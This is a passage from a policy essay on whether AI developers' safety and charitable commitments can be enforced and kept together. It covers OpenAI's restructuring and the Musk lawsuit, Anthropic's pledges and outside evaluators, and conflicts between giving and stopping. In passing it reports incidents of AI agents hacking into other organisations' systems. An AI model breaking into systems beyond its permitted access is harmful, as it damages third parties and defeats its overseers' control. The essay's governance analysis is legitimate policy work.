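Two failures are not much evidence, and in the Ben & Jerry's case the directors and their owner openly disagreed about a political question. Still, both groups had one enormous power and few small ones. Trustees who can only replace the board will hesitate to act over a single risky model, and may cause chaos if they do. Lesser powers would help, such as delaying a release for 90 days, ordering an outside test or publishing a dissent.

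### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's promises were easier to enforce than most because it began as a charity. American charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general can sue if they don't. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. Both set conditions for not objecting.

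The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the new public benefit corporation through the power it kept to appoint and remove directors, rather than through its 26% stake. The conditions also require directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

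These conditions are much easier to enforce than a mission statement. The power to halt a release is specific, and two attorneys general have legal grounds to object if OpenAI takes it away. But at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people holding that power were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general can step in, but they depend largely on what OpenAI tells them, and few of their staff could judge whether a model was safe to release.

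Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promise. He had given the non-profit $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for "stealing a charity". He wanted them to pay the non-profit more than $130 billion, and he asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that his donations came with no commitment that it would remain a non-profit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm.

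In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, and the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI broke a promise, although OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the case was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said he would appeal.

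Time limits on lawsuits suit a promise broken on one day better than one that a company abandons over many years, though they are sensible because memories fade and companies need to know whether they can still be sued. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, took Microsoft's money, and removed the cap on investors' returns in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step seems to be overreacting, but by waiting to see what follows, the donor may miss the deadline to sue over the early steps. Donors can avoid some of this problem by writing conditions into the gift, such as a right to a refund if the recipient changes its legal form.

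### Contracts and statutes

A contract makes clear who can sue. If Anthropic signed an agreement to transfer shares to a named charity by a fixed date, the charity could sue if the shares didn't arrive. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a charitable pledge is binding even if the charity hasn't acted in reliance on it, though not every court agrees. However, the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it without anyone else's consent, and a charity may not want to sue a donor who might give again.

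A statute binds a company whether or not it consents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty will matter mainly because of the publicity.

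The Californian law also leaves each developer to write its own framework, which rewards a company for promising less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the campaigner Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this. He says that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. As a result, the promises a court could enforce are not the ones Anthropic is best known for, though a lawyer would probably call this ordinary prudence. A legislature that wants more has to write the minimum standard itself.

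### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment to research risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including one on whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

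The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The three indicators in this area covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score on them was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

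The scores show that outsiders couldn't confirm almost half of what the companies had promised the American government. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. It may guard its weights well but keep quiet because describing the defences could help a thief. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly suited them. Nor does a high score show that a company is safe, or that the promise changed what it did. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a year and a half after the study's cut-off. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, written for particular kinds of company and followed, perhaps six months later, by a public account of what each company did to meet them.

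Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, asked whether a company's legal form makes a difference. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), published by the AI Now Institute, she examined Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI, which has changed its form twice, and Anthropic, with its Trust. She compared each company's structure with its conduct and concluded that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI, which is so high that every developer has to keep raising money, whatever its legal form.

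OpenAI is her best case, because it changed its legal form as it needed more capital, which suggests that the form adapted to its financial needs rather than restraining it. But the three companies are competing with each other under much the same pressures, so similar behaviour can't show that the Trust has no effect. Showing that would require knowing what Anthropic would have done without it. The financial pressure on Anthropic is also less simple than she suggests. According to thezvi, by June 2026 it still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

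Dario Amodei answered Calvin with counterexamples, such as Anthropic's decisions to delay its Mythos model and not to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the decisions Amodei listed cost Anthropic a good deal, so they count against the claim that companies always put money first. Lévesque's *Coming Soon*, which announced the report, makes the narrower claim that structure alone doesn't force companies to live up to their missions. The decisions don't count against that claim, because nobody has shown that the Trust made Anthropic take any of them, and the founders might have done the same in an ordinary corporation. The narrower claim is the one that matters to a regulator, because safeguards need to work even when the people in charge aren't good.

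### Evaluators and auditors

An evaluator inside the company could solve the problem Wang and colleagues raised. She could check who has access to the model weights and tell the public whether the company keeps its promise, without revealing anything useful to a thief.

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised "embedded evaluators" who would have "employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents", as quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Anthropic had just begun an eight-week arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

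The Blaze objects that METR has too many personal and ideological ties to Anthropic's leaders. A Substack writer, Kevin Bass, also alleges a financial conflict, claiming that some of METR's funding traces back to an early investor's Anthropic shares. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. METR says it takes no money from AI developers, though they give it free use of their models. If so, it is more financially independent of the companies it examines than an ordinary auditor, who is paid by the client. Even so, an evaluator should publish its funders' holdings in the companies it examines, so that readers don't have to rely on rumours.

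I worry more about who can end the arrangement, because an evaluator that needs the company's permission to stay has a reason to soften its findings. According to thezvi, METR recently questioned the method behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That is a good sign, but a harder test will come when an evaluator thinks the risk is high and the company wants to release the model the following week. The agreement should therefore settle in advance how long evaluators stay, what they may see, and whether they can publish without approval.

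On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It improves on the 2023 commitments by including an auditor. But if each company picks its own auditor and standard, passing an audit could mean something different at each company.

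Illinois requires audits by law, so a developer can't opt out when one becomes inconvenient, as it can by withdrawing from the Accord. But any audit law may achieve little if auditors only confirm that a company followed its own policy, because a company whose policy allows almost anything would pass. The auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write, and someone outside the company has to read the result.

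### Three promises graded

The table applies the five questions to Anthropic's pledge of shares to its Public Benefit Fund, its promise to delay "highly capable" models while it is clearly ahead, and its promise of embedded evaluators.

| Question | Share pledge | Safety threshold | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | Good for the first 5%, which anyone can count; poor for what the fund must do with it | Fair: it describes the models, but "significant lead" is vague | Fair: "employee-like access" means something, but employees differ in what they can see |
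| Who decides that the trigger has been met? | Fair: the share price is public, but the board may still refuse each extra 2% | Poor: Anthropic | Good: access is meant to be permanent, so there is no trigger |
| Who can change it? | Poor: Anthropic owns the fund | Poor: Anthropic, which went from version 3.0 of the policy to 3.4 in about five months | Poor: Anthropic, unless a contract prevents it |
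| Who can enforce it? | Poor: no outside recipient has a right to the shares | Poor: at most California, for whatever the legal framework repeats | Poor: evaluators can only leave and say why |
| Who outside can check? | Good: stock-market filings show the shares | Fair: evaluators can, if they see the evidence about rivals too | Good if they can publish freely, poor if not |

The share pledge does best, mainly because shares are easy to count. Anthropic also gives up no control, since the fund's shares have no votes while the fund holds them. The safety promise does worst, although it is the one that strangers' lives might depend on.

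All three promises score badly on change and enforcement, but Anthropic could improve the scores without promising more. It could move the shares, under a contract, to a charity with its own board. It could let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It could sign a three-year agreement with the evaluators that it can't end early and that gives them the right to publish. Each step would limit Anthropic's freedom and so make its promises more reliable.

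### When a company may revise its promise

Developers should be able to change their commitments, because AI moves fast. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biology. If researchers then find that the answers are widely available online, so that even harmless models score above 60%, keeping the promise would protect nobody. The developer should replace the test with one that is at least as strict, and ask outsiders to confirm that it is.

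A commitment becoming harder to keep is a weaker reason to abandon it, especially if the promise was meant to hold under that pressure. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a critic who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy "binds them to a mast". But Anthropic, unlike Ulysses, could release itself. When it dropped its pledge to pause in 2026, it cited competitors who might press ahead. A company that promises to hold back under competitive pressure can't treat that pressure as a surprise, and OpenAI had warned of a race in its Charter eight years earlier.

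A company can still argue that keeping the promise would now do harm. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that someone who has borrowed a weapon shouldn't return it to a friend who has since gone mad. Anthropic has a similar reason for not pausing if it is right that pausing while others continue would leave AI development to more dangerous developers. But a company that profits from breaking its promise, as Plato's borrower does not, needs better evidence, preferably judged by someone who doesn't profit.

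The timing of a change also matters. A company that loosens a threshold the week before its new model would cross it is changing the result for that model, whatever scientific reasons it gives. A simple safeguard is to apply any weaker rule only to models whose training hasn't begun. Anthropic said when it made its change that the situation it feared had not arisen, which counts in its favour.

### What a company owes to people who relied on it

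T. M. Scanlon's account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* explains why a good reason and an announcement may not be enough to justify dropping a commitment. Someone who carelessly leads others to count on something must take reasonable steps to prevent their loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A developer that publishes its current plans is in this position. But someone who deliberately assures people that she will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, must do it unless they release her or she has some special justification. This stricter duty applies to a developer that recruits staff and reassures legislators with a pledge to pause.

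What a developer owes also depends on what people lost. In 1936 the lawyers Lon Fuller and William Perdue distinguished three remedies for a broken promise: returning what the promisee gave, compensating her for losses from relying on it, and putting her where she would have been if the promisor had kept it. These can differ widely. In Musk's case, returning his donations would cost OpenAI $38 million plus interest, but he wanted $130 billion or more for the non-profit. That is closer to what he thought the non-profit would have had if OpenAI had kept the promise he alleged.

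Suppose a researcher took a job at a developer for $100,000 a year less than a rival offered, because the developer had pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous. Two years later, the developer drops the pledge. She has lost $200,000 by relying on it and spent two years advancing a technology she might otherwise have refused to work on. Money can't replace the pause, but the developer could let her leave with the shares she would have earned by staying and without any restriction on criticising the company. The cost would be modest for a frontier developer, but before dropping a pledge it would have to consider how many of its staff might accept the offer.

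A legislature that delayed a law because of the pledge has lost time, and the developer can only partly make up for that. The developer could keep the old pledge in force for a year after announcing the new one, so that legislators can act before the protection ends. It could also tell them privately about any model likely to reach the old threshold during that year.

Most of the people a safety promise protects have never read it, so they can't say they relied on it. They still lose a protection if the developer weakens the promise. The developer had a duty not to endanger them before it promised anything, and it can't change that duty by publishing a new version of its policy.

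## Testing whether the commitments can all be kept together

A developer can make every promise sincerely and later find that keeping one requires breaking another. Those who draft or judge the promises can look for such conflicts in advance.

To test whether its commitments can all be kept together, a company can first write each one in the form "if this happens, we will do that". It can then look for situations in which two of the conditions hold at once, and check whether any single course of action would keep both promises. If none would, the company should say in advance which promise will give way, so that people can allow for the exception. If it decides only when the conflict arises, it breaks its word to someone who had no warning.

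In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus imagined a card game in which black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the rules can't settle who wins, but in many rounds they don't conflict. Marcus concluded that a set of rules is consistent if people can obey all of them in at least some circumstances. She added that people should arrange their lives and institutions to avoid circumstances in which they can't.

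By her standard, two promises contradict each other only if nobody could ever keep both. A developer would contradict itself if it promised both to release every model on the day it was finished and to let outsiders test every finished model for a month before release. Developers rarely make this mistake. A practical conflict, like the one between the red ace and the black two, arises only in some situations. In a conflict of interest, the developer can keep both promises, but whoever decides whether one of them applies would gain by deciding that it doesn't. Judges who own shares in a company can still rule against it, but courts don't let them hear the case, because nobody could tell whether the shares had influenced them.

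Two promises not to do something can't conflict, since a developer can keep both by doing nothing. Conflicts therefore tend to arise between promises about benefits, which mostly require a developer to act, and promises about safety, which mostly require it not to.

| Pair | One commitment | The other commitment | When they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving and stopping | If our shares are valuable, we will use them for the public | If a model is unsafe, we will stop | Stopping lowers the value of the shares |
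| Access and restriction | If a model is useful, we will offer it to as many people as possible | If a capability is dangerous, we will withhold it | A useful model has a dangerous capability |
| Humanity and narrower groups | If AI produces gains, we will share them with everyone | If a nation or an investor has a claim on us, we will meet it | Both claims fall on the same money |
| Public input and reserved decisions | If a decision affects the public, we will let people have a say | If a decision concerns safety, our board will make it | The public and the board disagree |

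### Giving money and stopping unsafe work

The OpenAI Foundation pays for its gifts with its stake in OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Suppose a long stop cut OpenAI's value by 20%. At the valuation of $852 billion from March 2026, the owner of a 26% stake would lose:

0.26 × 0.20 × $852 billion ≈ $44 billion

That is $19 billion more than the $25 billion the Foundation has committed to health and AI resilience. The loss might be a little smaller. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the March round, and if the new shares diluted the Foundation in the same proportion as other shareholders, the Foundation was left with about 22% and would lose $38 billion. But the Foundation also held rights to further OpenAI shares, and a stop would probably reduce their value too. These rights were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes'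 *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The 20% is only an assumption. In the autumn of 2026, during a slump in AI shares, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Completes $11 Billion Portion Of Funding At $1.25 Trillion Value*. A stop of many months could plausibly cost more than that. A short one might cost very little, since OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November despite its pauses that summer.

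Even after a 20% fall, a 26% stake would be worth $177 billion, about seven times the Foundation's commitment. OpenAI would have to lose nearly nine-tenths of its value before the stake could no longer cover the commitment. The Foundation also set no timetable, so it could wait for the price to recover, although recipients would then wait longer for the money. The two promises are therefore compatible in almost any situation, but a conflict of interest remains.

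Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. But a director with no business ties could face the same conflict. If she is proud of the medical research the Foundation funds, she has a reason to hope the next model is safe enough to release. Because the money would go to patients rather than to her, she may find the temptation harder to recognise.

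Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works anyway. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. This evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models he meant and how much the delays cost.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, sees the link between the company and the Foundation as an advantage. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) says the Foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. A defender could argue that the link also helps safety, because a disaster would ruin the share price, so anyone who depends on the shares has a reason to prevent one.

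Taylor is right about the giving. On safety, the argument depends on how likely the disaster is. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model leads to an accident that makes the shares worthless. If stopping costs 20% of their value, a shareholder who cares only about money will prefer to stop when:

0.8 > 1 − *p*

This is true only if *p* is above 20%. If stopping costs 1%, she will still prefer to release the model at any risk below 1%, even if the accident could kill everyone. Aligned incentives protect the public from blunders that would probably ruin the company, but much less from unlikely catastrophes, because a share price reflects only the losses that reach shareholders.

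### Wide access and dangerous capabilities

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is useful for ordinary work, but OpenAI rated its ability to carry out cyberattacks "Critical". Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that vetted organisations got the model first, other users complained, and Sam Altman promised to get it into "everyone's hands".

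OpenAI avoided the conflict by limiting who can use the model's advanced cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, as OpenAI said at the launch, but organisations that defend computer systems can apply for greater access through a programme called Daybreak. In August, Daybreak had added a higher tier that gives partners a more powerful cybersecurity model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November, OpenAI announced a separate model for finding exploitable weaknesses in software, also available through Daybreak (*GPT‑6 Cyber*).

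OpenAI can keep both promises if the promise of access covers products and not every capability. It could have said from the start that everyone gets the model except for capabilities it judges too dangerous for general use. Instead, OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first among the five principles in its public policy agenda, and readers can't tell from that order what happens when the principles conflict.

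The solution is unfair to small organisations. A large bank with its own security team can use the model to find the holes in its software before criminals do. A small clinic may have nobody who could apply to the programme, let alone use the model, so criminals may attack the clinic instead. OpenAI could reduce this unfairness by giving early access to the companies that write software for clinics.

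OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because the organisations it vets are potential customers and it earns more if it approves more of them. A restriction therefore needs a published test for when it will end, such as a fall in the number of serious weaknesses the model can still find in widely used software. Without such a test, the pressure to keep Altman's promise to everyone else will probably determine when it ends.

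### Humanity, one nation and investors

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the company (2025) describes the non-profit's charitable assets in the state as assets that "benefit the People of California". About one in 200 people in the world lives in California. Whether the two aims conflict depends on what the non-profit funds. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease could help people in both Fresno and Nairobi, but a dollar given to a food bank in Fresno can't also go to one in Nairobi.

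Altman's proposal to give the American government 5% of OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the company's other commitments. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the shares would come from. If OpenAI issued new ones, every owner's share of the company would shrink by a twentieth, and a 26% holder would lose about $11 billion. If the Foundation handed over its own shares, it would lose the whole $42.6 billion, other investors would lose nothing, and Americans would be getting shares that OpenAI had already promised to humanity.

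Sometimes a government settles the conflict. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an American export control directive, and it had to satisfy officials about safety before restoring access. Had it promised uninterrupted access, it could not lawfully have kept that promise, however it was worded. But a developer that promises to benefit the world can say in advance that its home government may limit how it does so.

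Investors are a more constant pressure. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). At that rate, the $11 billion it raised in November would cover about three months of losses, though an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. If a long stop frightened investors away, OpenAI might have to choose between resuming early and failing to pay its bills. A promise to stop for as long as safety requires is therefore much more believable from a company with a cash reserve.

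### Public input and decisions the company keeps

Before its restructuring, OpenAI asked a commission of current and former non-profit leaders how it should use its charitable assets. The commission held forums across California, gave non-binding advice, and disbanded after its report, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI followed the commission's recommendation to set up a $50 million fund for community groups. The commission also wanted a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business, but all but one of the restructured Foundation's directors were also directors of the company.

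OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only promised to listen. But if it went further and agreed to follow a citizens' assembly's votes on which models to release, the assembly might vote to release one that the safety committee considered dangerous. No decision could then satisfy both. OpenAI could prevent this by giving the assembly only a veto, so that a release needed both bodies' approval. If either refused, holding the model back would keep both promises. However, people who need the model would have to wait whenever either body was too cautious.

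A veto is less useful for deciding who should receive money, because somebody has to choose the recipients. The company could instead hand the whole decision to others. Bella DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich, told Gamboa for *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026) that AI companies can't define their own altruistic mandate and that the public has to. Her argument is easier to accept for gifts than for an emergency stop, because gifts can wait.

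### Counting a benefit twice

Developers often answer worries about risk by pointing to future benefits, such as cures for diseases. This can be a good argument if the benefits are large enough and reach the people who bear the risk. But there is a problem when a developer also presents those benefits as its gift to humanity.

Suppose a developer exposes everyone to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. At the British regulator's figure of £1 million per death, that risk is valued at £100 per person. The developer then gives everyone free services worth £100. It can count those services as compensation for the risk or as a gift, but not both. If it owed each person £100 for the risk, only the value above £100 would be a gift, so services worth £150 would include a gift of £50.

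We can check for double counting by asking whether the developer would still owe the benefit if the risk didn't exist. If it would, perhaps because it promised the benefit or because people's writing went into the model, the benefit can't also count as compensation for the risk. In its mission, OpenAI promises benefits whether or not its models are dangerous. So if OpenAI owes the public something for the risks of Astra, it owes that in addition to what it already promised.

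A developer can sometimes honestly keep two promises with one payment. A grant for medical research in Fresno could count towards both a promise to fund health and a promise to spend money in California, as long as neither promise was meant to add to the other. But debts that arise for separate reasons add up, so a tenant who breaks his landlord's window can't pay for the glass and the rent with the same £100.

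The Foundation's own spending raises this question. Taylor's $25 billion commitment covers health and "AI resilience", which includes reducing the risks of AI, but he doesn't say how much will go to each. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the resilience programme will prepare for biological threats, both natural and AI-enabled, and try to make AI tools safer for young users. Preparing for a natural pandemic is a gift, but OpenAI already owes its customers a ChatGPT that is safe for teenagers, and the agreement with California requires it to reduce risks to them. If the Foundation pays for that work, it saves the company an expense.

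A developer could fairly reply that the benefits and the risks come as a package. It could then claim credit only for the benefit left after subtracting the risk, and it would have to show that each person it endangers benefits overall. The benefits also arrive only if things go well, so people would miss out on the compensation if the catastrophe happened.

A developer can also use the same benefit to justify the risk of each new model. Suppose a cure for cancer would be worth a 2% risk of catastrophe. If a developer takes that risk with one model, fails to find the cure, and takes another 2% risk with the next model for the same cure, it has taken about twice the risk the cure was worth. This is another reason to limit the total risk from all releases.

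### Four ways to restore consistency

Rawls ranked his principles of justice in lexical order, the way a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A developer that gave safety this priority would consider benefits only when choosing between equally safe options. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every release, because withholding a model is nearly always a little safer. A workable version needs a risk threshold above which the developer considers only safety and below which it also weighs benefits.

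The condition that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions comes closest to such a rule. But that condition puts the mission above profit, not safety above benefits, and the mission is to benefit humanity. A director could argue that a stop would make humanity worse off by leaving $44 billion less for medical research. The condition clearly stops her from considering the Foundation's wealth for its own sake, but perhaps not from considering the patients that wealth could help. OpenAI could close this gap by stating that directors must ignore the Foundation's holdings and future grants when they decide on safety.

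The rule's limits are also uncertain. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue, and in 2025 it criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Directors might therefore have to ignore investors when deciding whether to release a model, but not when deciding whether to oppose a law about releasing models. Even a well-drafted priority rule harms some people, including sick people who would have benefited from a withheld model that turned out to be safe.

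Weighing is more flexible. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross argued that duties such as keeping promises and preventing harm all count, but that none always overrides the others. Someone who misses an appointment to help accident victims does the right thing, though she still owes something to the person she kept waiting. Weighing suits small risks, since few people would want to delay a good cancer test over a minor fault. But outsiders can't predict the result or prove that the company got it wrong, and a conflict of interest can affect every judgement. I would use weighing only for risks below a safety threshold set by someone other than the company.

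Another solution is to separate the body that gives money from the body that decides on safety. When non-profit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own governance, including the California Endowment. The OpenAI Foundation could similarly transfer its 26% stake to an independent charity while keeping the safety committee and its special class of shares. This would not weaken its control, which comes from the special shares.

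The charity would then have no power over safety. The safety committee would have no endowment to protect, but it would also have no money of its own, so it would depend on the company for staff and resources. The agreement with California obliges the company to provide them, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee currently has any dedicated staff.

Independent directors alone would not achieve the same thing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that observers compare OpenAI's structure with that of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls drug companies, but critics point out that the foundation has a fully independent board. Such a board has no second duty to the business, but its foundation still gets poorer when the business does.

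Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to diversify by holding assets other than OpenAI shares. It mainly worries that a crash in AI shares could destroy the charitable money, but diversifying would also reduce the conflict of interest. If the owner of a 26% stake sold half of it, a 20% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the owner $22 billion instead of $44 billion. To bring the loss below $1 billion, the minimum the Foundation planned to spend in 2026, the owner would have to sell about 98% of the stake.

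Selling half the Foundation's stake would take years. That half would be worth about $110 billion, and OpenAI has struggled to find investors for $20 billion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). The Foundation would also give up much of its share of any future windfall, and it would have to choose its new investments carefully, because shares in Google, Meta and Nvidia fell in the same slump.

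The Foundation could avoid having to find buyers by giving OpenAI shares directly to other charities, if the company allowed the transfers. Those charities could decide when to sell, and the Foundation would have less to lose the next time its safety committee considered stopping a model.
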